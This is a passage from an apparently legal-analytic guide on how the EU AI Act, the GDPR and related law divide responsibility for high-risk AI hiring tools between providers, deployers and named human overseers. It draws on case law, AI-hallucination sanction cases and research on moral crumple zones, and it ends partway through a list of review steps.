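A provider can satisfy the item on accuracy and still tell the customer little. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that accuracy requires a standard for judging outputs right or wrong, and that many of the tasks people give to AI agents have none. Ranking applicants has the same problem. If the manual lists 91% accuracy, measured by how often the software agreed with recruiters' past choices at other companies, a ranker that copies those recruiters' prejudices will score well, so the firm should ask what counted as a correct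 answer.

The provider's instructions both limit the firm's duties and add to them. Suppose the provider of CV-ranking software states in the manual that it tested the software on CVs in English and German, and instructs customers to open by hand every file the software marks as hard to read. The firm doesn't have to study the ranking model, but it must open those files, and it knows that the tests didn't cover CVs in French.

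A provider could exploit this by writing instructions that nobody can realistically follow. If the manual told recruiters to spend ten minutes independently assessing each rejected application, the firm's 1,800 rejections would take 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that some American software suppliers have pushed risk management onto their users, which works badly when users have responsibility but no practical control. Article 14 offers some protection, because an instruction that no ordinary customer could carry out suggests that the provider has not designed the system for effective oversight.

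Vague instructions are more likely. A manual that only advises recruiters to "apply professional judgement" breaches Article 13, and the provider is responsible for the breach. Most of the firm's own duties, such as appointing a competent overseer, do not depend on a good manual. Its duty to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions" is less clear when the instructions have no useful content. No authority has yet had to decide how far a poor manual excuses a deployer, because the duties do not apply yet. Until one does, the safest course is to ask the supplier questions in writing, keep the replies and write working rules to fill the gaps.

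### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's duties without developing anything. This happens, for example, if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as the firm would if it offered the ranking software to its subsidiaries as its own product. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces a proviso that allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, but only in this case. A company logo on the online application form probably does not transfer the provider's duties to the firm, since applicants see the form and not the ranking system, but the text is not clear on this.

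A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. For example, an employer is making ordinary use of a hiring system when it changes the weight given to work experience with a slider described in the manual. Retraining the ranking model on the employer's own past hires could well be a substantial modification, unless the provider foresaw it in the conformity assessment.

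The last way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. This is the easiest to do by accident because it may take no technical work, only one department starting to use the system for something new.

In each case, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider for its other customers. In May 2026 the European Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on when the three cases apply. IPEX, the EU parliaments' platform for exchanging documents, has a list of planned guidance that also includes guidance on substantial modification.

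### A personnel department with a general chatbot

Suppose the firm cancels the recruitment package, and its personnel department pastes all 2,400 monthly applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The chatbot's terms of service forbid use in recruitment. Who counts as the provider then depends on the rest of the supplier's material.

If a supplier's terms ban using its chatbot to compare job candidates but its website shows recruiters doing so, the chatbot is already high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the supplier remains its provider. A firm that uses the chatbot this way is a deployer, and it probably breaches both its contract and Article 26 of the EU AI Act by ignoring the supplier's terms.

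If the supplier consistently excludes recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold. The department has then given it a new purpose, and the firm most likely becomes the provider. DLA Piper also reads the draft as placing the regulatory burden on the organisation that determines and directs a high-risk use. The firm could object that the draft distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and that its recruiters only misused the chatbot. That defence might work if one employee had tried it once on forty CVs, but it is weak if a department does it every month.

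As the provider, the firm would need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and would have to register the AI system in the EU database. The Act lets providers of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. But the firm would have to document how the system was developed and tested, which only the chatbot's maker knows.

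The Digital Omnibus appears to solve this problem. Under the amended Article 25(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. It must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that the provisional deal would make breaches of such duties punishable, and the final text does.

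However, the original provider's duty to share information does not apply if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's supplier has specified this. The firm would therefore have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them, so the only sensible course is to stop using the chatbot for the high-risk purpose.

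It is fair that a supplier need not support a use it has refused, but the exception makes refusal attractive. One consistently worded ban keeps a chatbot out of the high-risk class and frees its maker from helping customers who want to use it properly for recruitment. A company that sells a dedicated recruitment package built on another company's language model is better placed, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that secures the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus extended that paragraph to suppliers of AI models.

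### What a contract can and cannot shift

The firm cannot transfer its duties under Article 26 to its supplier by contract. Even if the supplier promises to "assume all obligations under the AI Act", the authority can still penalise the firm for having no competent overseer. The parties can, however, decide which information the supplier must provide and who bears the cost when something goes wrong.

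Standard software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If a firm pays €30,000 a year for software that screens applicants, and rejected applicants win €100,000 from the firm, this cap leaves the firm to pay at least €70,000. The firm can try to negotiate a higher cap for discrimination and data protection claims. A supplier's promise to reimburse regulatory fines is less dependable, because national laws differ on whether a company can pass on a fine.

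The EU's model clauses for buying AI are a useful starting point for a contract. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full set makes many of the Act's requirements contractual obligations to the customer. The supplier must provide technical documentation and instructions, build in human oversight, submit to audits and help the customer explain individual decisions. The clauses also specify who may use which data. They leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the main contract, so they would not raise the €30,000 cap.

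The clauses were written for public bodies, but a private firm can borrow them. The Act does not yet entitle the firm to an Article 13 manual, and may never do so if the package keeps the firm's system exempt as an older one, but a contract can require a manual from the day it is signed. A firm with 400 staff may have little power to insist on this with a large supplier, but it can ask several suppliers and compare their answers before it buys.

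Suppose the supplier also sells human review, and promises that trained specialists will check the rejections. The firm cannot tell from the output whether these specialists are any good. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the supplier can make such a promise credible only by agreeing to pay if the review fails. Let *v* be the value at stake and *θ* the probability that the customer can prove a failure. To make the customer whole on average, the payment *L* must satisfy

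*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

With €20,000 at stake and a 50% chance of proving the failure, the agreed payment *L* must be at least €40,000. Courts in some countries reduce agreed payments to roughly the actual loss, and a supplier cannot credibly promise more than its capital and insurance allow. If a court would enforce only €20,000, the deployer can no longer use the clause to tell a supplier with real specialists from one without them. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated his model rather than estimating it from court data, so it can't predict what a judge will do. But it explains why a promise to compensate only for the loss may be too weak when failures are hard to prove.

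### Controllers and processors

Data protection law divides responsibility differently. Under the GDPR, the *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The firm is the controller because it decides to collect and rank applications. The supplier that runs the software for the firm is normally the processor.

Under the AI Act, the firm follows the supplier's instructions, but under the GDPR it instructs the supplier what to do with applicants' data. The AI Act places most obligations on the supplier, as provider, while the GDPR places most on the firm, as controller.

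| Situation | The firm | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses the package as sold | Deployer and controller | Provider and processor |
| The supplier also trains its own models on the applications | Deployer and controller | Provider; processor for the ranking, controller for the training |
| The firm ranks CVs with a general chatbot whose supplier consistently forbids it | Probably provider, and controller | No longer provider of that system; usually processor under a business contract |

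The supplier's own use of the data (middle row) needs a separate legal basis, and the firm should not allow that use by accepting standard terms without reading them. Even in the first row, the firm must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of compliance and have a written contract that limits the supplier to documented instructions.

The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions can also cover a score that someone else uses to make the formal decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the restrictions may apply to the ranking if the firm's recruiters nearly always follow it. The firm, as the controller, would then be responsible for complying with them, even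 though it did not design the ranking.

### Who enforces the duties

Each member state's market surveillance authority can demand documents from most providers and deployers, investigate them and order corrections. Anyone who suspects a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR separately. Under the AI Act's amended Article 77, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to obtain AI Act documents for them.

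Applicants also have rights directly against the firm. Once the high-risk rules apply, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain clearly what role the system played. According to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the deployer's notice should mention this right, along with the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes. The firm must answer the applicant even if it depends on the supplier for part of the explanation.

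The Omnibus gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office has the same power over systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep power over these systems in some fields, such as critical infrastructure and regulated products, but not in recruitment.

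This power covers providers, and it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a firm uses an office assistant from a provider that makes its own model, the AI Office supervises the provider and the national authority supervises the firm. When the national authority suspects that the provider is at fault, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will act. The authority can still pursue the firm in the meantime, and may start there if it is under pressure to act.

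Breaches of Article 26 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to *small mid-caps*, somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. If the firm has a turnover of €80 million and is not part of a bigger group, it qualifies, and its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €2.4 million. The same limits apply to providers that breach their main duties and to companies that refuse the cooperation required by Article 25. Member states can also issue warnings and other non-monetary penalties.

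### Compensation for people harmed

None of this money goes to the people harmed. The AI Act contains no right to damages, so a victim has to rely on other laws, which cover some kinds of loss much better than others.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. As Bauer notes, it also gives claimants a right to disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

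That helps a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but not most rejected job applicants. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely economic losses, such as a lost job, or discrimination alone. The Directive holds manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, so a deployer falls outside it unless, for example, the deployer substantially modifies the product.

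The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more of the deployer's responsibility. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, if a claimant showed that a deployer had not used or monitored a high-risk system according to its instructions, the claimant could, under certain conditions, have asked the court to presume that this failure caused the harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence. The Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025, and Bauer reports no successor.

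An applicant harmed by the firm's poor oversight can still seek redress in two main ways. The first is EU discrimination law, which applies to employers whatever tools they use. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, but such facts are difficult to find for someone who sees only a rejection letter. The second is the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by unlawful processing of their data. The controller is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

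Neither route works for every victim. Suppose the package misreads a date and ranks a strong applicant 2,000th, and the overseer would have noticed the error if she had opened the file. The error had nothing to do with sex, age or origin. The applicant might argue that the firm processed inaccurate data, but would have trouble proving that she would otherwise have got the job. Negligence law varies between countries, and in some, such as Germany, it rarely compensates purely economic loss. The applicant may therefore receive nothing, although the supplier and the firm were both at fault.

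### Two lawsuits over who must answer

Two North American cases have tested liability for AI systems, one against a deployer and the other against a supplier. In the deployer case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, but another page of the website explained that the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

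Air Canada had to pay because the customer had dealt with the airline, so the tribunal did not need to ask who had built the chatbot. Any claim against a supplier was a matter for Air Canada to pursue. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute for a company that uses bought software to answer customers in its name.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday but not the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated the screening of applicants to Workday and made it their agent. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an e-mail program, which takes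 no part in the decision. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

The two rulings show that an American supplier cannot end such a case at the outset by arguing that it is not the employer, but neither decided whether the software discriminated. Under the agent theory, the supplier can be sued as well as the employer, who remains liable for its own hiring. If Mobley had sued in Europe over the firm's package, the firm would have been the obvious defendant.

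### Colorado's division between developer and deployer

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law dividing duties over high-risk AI between *developers* and *deployers*, which correspond roughly to the EU's providers and deployers. The law required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation, and deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

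The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Developers must still tell deployers what the technology is for and what its limits are. Deployers must notify people when the technology is used in important decisions such as hiring, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Colorado rewrote these rules before they took effect, so an employer there should rely on the enacted text rather than older summaries.

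The EU requires human oversight while the AI system runs, whether or not anyone complains, whereas Colorado's human review comes after a bad result and depends on the person asking for it. If 5% of the firm's rejected applicants asked, recruiters would review 90 cases a month instead of supervising a process that produces 1,800 rejections. That is much less work, but it misses applicants who never suspect a mistake.

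### Whether the Act asks too little or too much of deployers

Some critics think the AI Act places too few duties on deployers. In a 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Lilian Edwards, a British professor of internet law, argued that the draft treated AI too much like an ordinary product, with most duties on the maker and few on the organisations that choose where and on whom to use it. Legislators later added the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation, which address part of her criticism. But most private employers are exempt from the assessment, and no rule sets minimum time or staffing for oversight.

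Others worry that deployers have to answer for systems they cannot inspect. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, calls the Commission's draft approach to general-purpose tools "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, with consequences for deployers as well as providers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model makers have the technical expertise while deployers know the setting, and that some risks appear only when a model is used in a particular setting. They find that agents widen this gap in knowledge, and they doubt that disclosure by providers is enough to close it.

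The worry about inspection is most convincing in the chatbot case, where the firm would have to provide documentation that only the supplier could write. It is less convincing for Article 26, because much of what a deployer must monitor is visible from outside the system. The firm can discover that the package puts nearly everyone over 55 near the bottom by having someone compare its own rankings with the applicants' ages, without seeing the source code. For sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin or disability, the Omnibus now lets deployers process the data needed to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. It expressly does not oblige them to look for bias, which supports Edwards's side of the argument.

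## Who is responsible inside the deploying organisation

The AI Act places its duties on the deployer as an organisation and leaves the firm largely free to organise its own people. However, Article 26(2) requires the firm to assign oversight of the recruitment package to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these four terms, so a firm may be tempted to meet them only in its documents. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the senior recruiter can open a rejected application or has time to read it.

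### What an overseer needs

*Competence* means that the overseer can judge the system's output without relying on the system. For the CV ranker, the overseer needs recruitment experience and knowledge of the weaknesses listed in the manual. A data analyst who has never hired anyone may not recognise a good applicant ranked 1,900th. An experienced recruiter may trust the ranking of a French CV if nobody has told her that the provider tested the system only on English and German ones.

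*Training* has to cover this package, because a general AI course will not teach the overseer how to reverse a rejection in it. In a useful session, she would review past applications that the package ranked badly, learn about automation bias and suspend the software once as a drill. She needs a shorter session whenever the provider replaces the model.

The overseer needs the *authority* to reverse a rejection without asking anyone, and to suspend the whole package if something is wrong with it. If only the head of personnel can order a suspension and he is on holiday, the firm will suspend a risky system too late. A sensible rule lets the overseer suspend the package without approval but lets only the head of personnel restart it. The firm also needs a plan for reading applications while the package is suspended, because an overseer who knows that nobody is free to read them will hesitate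 to suspend it. About 120 applications arrive every working day, and at four minutes each they would keep one recruiter busy full-time.

*Support* mostly means time. An overseer who has one hour a day to check 90 rejections can spend 40 seconds on each. Spending three minutes on each would take four and a half hours, more than half her working day. She also needs access to the original applications, the instructions for use, the logs and a named contact at the provider. Too much volume can overwhelm even people whose whole job is checking. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, recalls press reports that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

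Article 26 does not protect an overseer from being penalised for using her authority, and a firm can penalise her without meaning to. For example, a recruiter who oversees an AI hiring system could lose money by suspending it if her bonus depends on filling vacancies within 30 days.

The GDPR protects people in a similar position better, because it bars an employer from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing that job. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a recruiter who moves an applicant from place 900 to place 50 is not reporting a breach. The firm therefore has to write its own protection into the overseer's appointment. It could promise that suspending the system in good faith will not affect her pay or appraisal, set no target for the number of overrides, and let her go directly to the board if the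 head of personnel puts pressure on her. The same document can record her hours, access rights, training dates and deputy, which would make it much better evidence of oversight than an organisational chart.

### Dividing the work

The overseer cannot do everything that Article 26 requires. For example, she does not negotiate contracts and should not audit herself. The Act does not prescribe a division of labour, but the following one would work for the recruitment package.

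| Role | Who in the firm | Tasks | What they can decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The directors | Approve the use of the package and the overseers' hours; read a report on it twice a year | To stop using the package for good |
| Business owner | Head of personnel | Answers for the results; keeps the register entry current; informs applicants and staff; reports risks and incidents to the provider and the authority | To change settings within the instructions; to restart the package after a suspension |
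| Overseers | Two senior recruiters | One checks individual rejections, the other watches for changes in the pattern | To reverse a rejection; to suspend the package |
| IT and procurement | IT manager and buyer | Set access rights; keep the logs; pass on notices of updates; negotiate the supplier's duties to inform | To leave a new AI function switched off until someone has reviewed it |
| Data protection officer | An employee or outside specialist | Advises on the data protection impact assessment; monitors compliance with the GDPR | To contact the data protection authority |
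| Internal audit | Someone from finance or an outside auditor | Checks every year, from actual cases, whether the others do their jobs | Which cases to examine |

In a firm of 400, one person may have to fill several of these roles. The head of personnel could also handle the contract, but he should not audit the package, since he would be checking his own work. The data protection officer should not own the package, because its owner decides how the firm ranks applicants and so determines the purposes and means of processing their personal data. The GDPR forbids conflicts of interest in the officer's post, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that also having tasks of that kind may create one.

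The head of personnel has his own conflict of interest, because he benefits from fast hiring and also manages the people who can slow it down. The table therefore assigns the decision on the overseers' hours to the board. If he set those hours, he could weaken oversight by giving the recruiters more vacancies to fill, which would leave them less time for oversight.

The firm can test this division of responsibilities by tracing a single event. Suppose the provider announces on a Friday that it will replace the ranking model on Monday. The notice goes to the IT manager, who has to know to pass it to the head of personnel. The head of personnel has to decide whether the firm's classification still holds and tell both overseers about the change. The data protection officer has to consider whether the impact assessment needs changing. If the IT manager doesn't pass the notice on, the overseers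 will judge the new model's rankings on Monday as if the old model had produced them.

The European Union has a similar scheme for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment in the code to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In the firm, these would correspond roughly to the board, the head of personnel, the data protection officer together with IT, and internal audit. The recruiters who oversee the package have no exact counterpart, because "risk oversight" in the code means supervising how the company manages risk, whereas human oversight in the AI Act means supervising a running system. The code doesn't apply to the firm, but the firm would also benefit from its requirement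 that companies give the people with these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

### AI literacy and the overseer's competence

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, covers far more people than the two overseers. It has applied since February 2025 to every AI system the firm uses, including the office assistant and the spam filter. At first, the firm had to take measures to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has had to take measures to "support the development" of their AI literacy. Under the new text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the firm need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

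The firm therefore does not breach Article 4 if an accountant takes a good course and learns nothing. Offering no training or guidance would be a breach, and so, probably, would sending all 400 staff the same leaflet, because the measures must take into account what people already know, where they use AI and whom it affects. The duty also covers outsiders who operate AI on the firm's behalf, such as agency recruiters.

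The European Union explains in a recital that stakeholders had found that a strict duty did not suit all types of companies, and that it burdened smaller ones in particular. It also describes AI literacy there as a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

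The firm has a separate and stricter duty for its overseers. Article 4 requires it to make an effort on AI literacy for all staff, but Article 26(2) requires that overseers actually have the "necessary competence", wording the Omnibus did not change. Recital 91 of the original Act also still includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in that competence, so the firm must ensure a level of literacy for its two overseers that it no longer has to ensure for the other 398 staff. An hour-long online course might satisfy Article 4 for most of those staff, but it would not qualify anyone to supervise the CV ranker.

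The Act lists fines for breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 4, for which member states can set their own penalties. Of the two, only Article 4 applies so far.

### Informing workers and their representatives

Under Article 26(7), the firm must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses the package. The text on the European Commission's page refers to EU and national rules on how employers inform workers, where such rules apply. The paragraph doesn't require anyone's consent or specify what the notice must contain beyond the fact that the package will be used. A helpful notice would also explain the package's purpose, the start date, who oversees it and where staff can complain.

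The recruiters who operate the package are also subject to it if it records how quickly each recruiter works and how often she overrides the ranking, and managers use those figures in appraisals. The firm should then inform the recruiters, which it might overlook if it assumes that only employees who apply for internal vacancies are affected.

National law often goes further, and much of it already applies. A 2002 EU directive requires member states to ensure that employees are informed and consulted about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Each country chose whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20.

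In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone, so a recruitment package that logs each recruiter's clicks would normally need an agreement. The employer also needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays for the expert.

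Employers in France must consult their works councils about new technology, but the councils cannot veto it. But in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its council, although the company argued that it was only running a pilot. If the firm has staff in either country, it should start these talks well before December 2027, and it can't avoid them by calling the first months a trial. The main issue in negotiations will probably be who may see the recruiters' records, which is a matter of privacy as well as labour law.

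### How courts and clients treat professionals who pass on AI errors

No court has yet applied Article 26(2), but courts and clients have had to decide how to treat professionals who passed on an AI system's errors as their own work. The best-documented cases concern court filings that cite precedents invented by a chatbot. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) collects rulings from dozens of countries, mainly those in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Not all of these cases led to a lawyer being punished, since some parties represent themselves and some courts impose no penalty. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed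 cases in October.

Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, so it is not evidence that lawyers check more carefully. The count could also fall faster than the number of errors, because a real judgment cited for something it never decided is harder to notice than a judgment that does not exist.

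Penalties vary widely. A lawyer in Ontario had to pay the provincial law society 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such figure in Canada. In a Massachusetts insurance case, a federal judge barred a Californian lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after he relied on fictitious and inaccurate citations in three filings (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

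A court may penalise only some of the people who put their names to the same error. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, told the court that he had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His lack of time and his candour may both have helped him avoid a sanction.

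Clients can hold the whole organisation responsible, as happened to the consultancy Deloitte in Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients worked as intended. After the report was published in July 2025, an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including two books attributed to a real law professor. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

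The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Letters the department later released show that Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and complete and format citations, which probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department complained that Deloitte staff had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning AI as the cause, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars.

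Deloitte refunded a little over a fifth of a contract originally worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, based on figures in CFO Dive. It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. In a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), the chief executive of Deloitte in Australia took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". She blamed no individual, though she mentioned action under internal policies. A year later, the government of Western Australia asked for money back over another Deloitte report prepared with AI, on universities. That report contained fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026).

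These professionals had more control than many overseers do. A lawyer can choose whether to use a chatbot, look up every citation and refuse to file the brief, so it seems fair to blame one who files without checking. Blaming the recruiter who has 40 seconds per rejection would be much harder to justify, because the recruiter chose neither the software nor the pace.

### Whether a named overseer improves accountability or absorbs the blame

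*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, though that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it. This can happen without anyone intending it, just because the operator was the last person to touch the controls.

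One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to explaining the accident by those mistakes alone.

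Elish opens her article with a less clear-cut case. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on her phone, that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and that its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible because she could have braked, but she was the only one convicted for a failure with several causes.

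Later works apply the idea to AI in offices and hospitals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who is blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice on medicines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that freezes customers' accounts after a human reviewer, who handles 300 proposals a day, approves each freeze. Under the GDPR, the organisation remains accountable whatever the reviewer decides. The book treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed and says the organisation should correct the reasoning that led the agent to propose the freezes.

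Appointing an overseer may also make a bad system look acceptable. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without specifying what the human can see or change. They quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

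Removing the named person would not solve this, because there might then be nobody to answer for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call a place where responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". They argue that organisations create these sinks through how they design their technology and procedures, and that AI does not create them by itself. Accountability depends on rewards and penalties, which influence people but not software. They propose keeping clear and just lines of human accountability and making sure that people who work with AI can verify that it functions correctly.

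The word "just" brings their position close to Elish's. Schmitz and Bryson describe the traditional bargain of public service, in which officials accept narrow limits on their discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. An overseer in a crumple zone has the same narrow limits but still gets the blame. Clear lines of accountability therefore work only if the people who can be punished also have discretion.

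In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system limit participants to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible when the AI gave them fewer options. If people in real organisations judge the same way, a supplier that removes options from the overseer's screen will not get more of the blame for what follows. The researchers recommend that designers give overseers enough knowledge and influence to be genuinely responsible.

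Whether the firm's overseer is accountable or merely exposed to blame depends on her working conditions. Suppose she confirms the rejection of the strong applicant ranked 2,000th, whose date the package misread. If she had 40 seconds, saw only the score and had lost a bonus after her last suspension, Elish's argument applies, and disciplining her would not fix the cause. If she had three minutes, the full application and a written guarantee against reprisals, she could have prevented the error, and it is reasonable to ask her why she did not.

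Even then, she should not be the only one held accountable. The head of personnel chose the settings, the board approved the hours and the provider built the date reader. Elish studied a few accidents and how people explained them, while Schmitz and Bryson argue from theories of public administration, so the firm cannot learn from either work how much a named overseer reduces errors. Both works do give the firm a reason to begin any inquiry with the hours, information and powers the overseer had, and only then to examine how she used them.

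## How a person reviews individual outputs

Suppose the overseer opens the file of the strong applicant whom the package ranked 2,000th because it misread a date. Whether she notices the mistake depends on what the screen shows and how long she can spend on the file. Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. These can serve as steps for reviewing this application.

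### The five abilities applied to one file

The overseer first has to know where a ranking can go wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The software extracts facts from the CV, turns them and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how closely the lists match, and ranks applicants by score. A recruiter then makes the final decision. In this case, the applicant wrote "sales manager since 2019", but the package recorded a job that began and ended in 2019. The later stages worked correctly, but they used less than one year of experience instead of seven.

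1. *Understand the system and notice anomalies.* The recruiter should know from the instructions and her training that the package can misread dates. To notice it in this file, she needs the original CV beside the facts that the package extracted. "Experience: 0 years" next to a two-page career gives the mistake away, while a screen with only a score hides it.
2. *Stay aware of automation bias.* A provider might try to meet this requirement with a warning message, but a recruiter who clicks it away 90 times a day soon stops reading it. Hiding the rank until she has opened the CV would help more. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), even the colours of a display can incline people to accept a decision hastily. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions use personal data.
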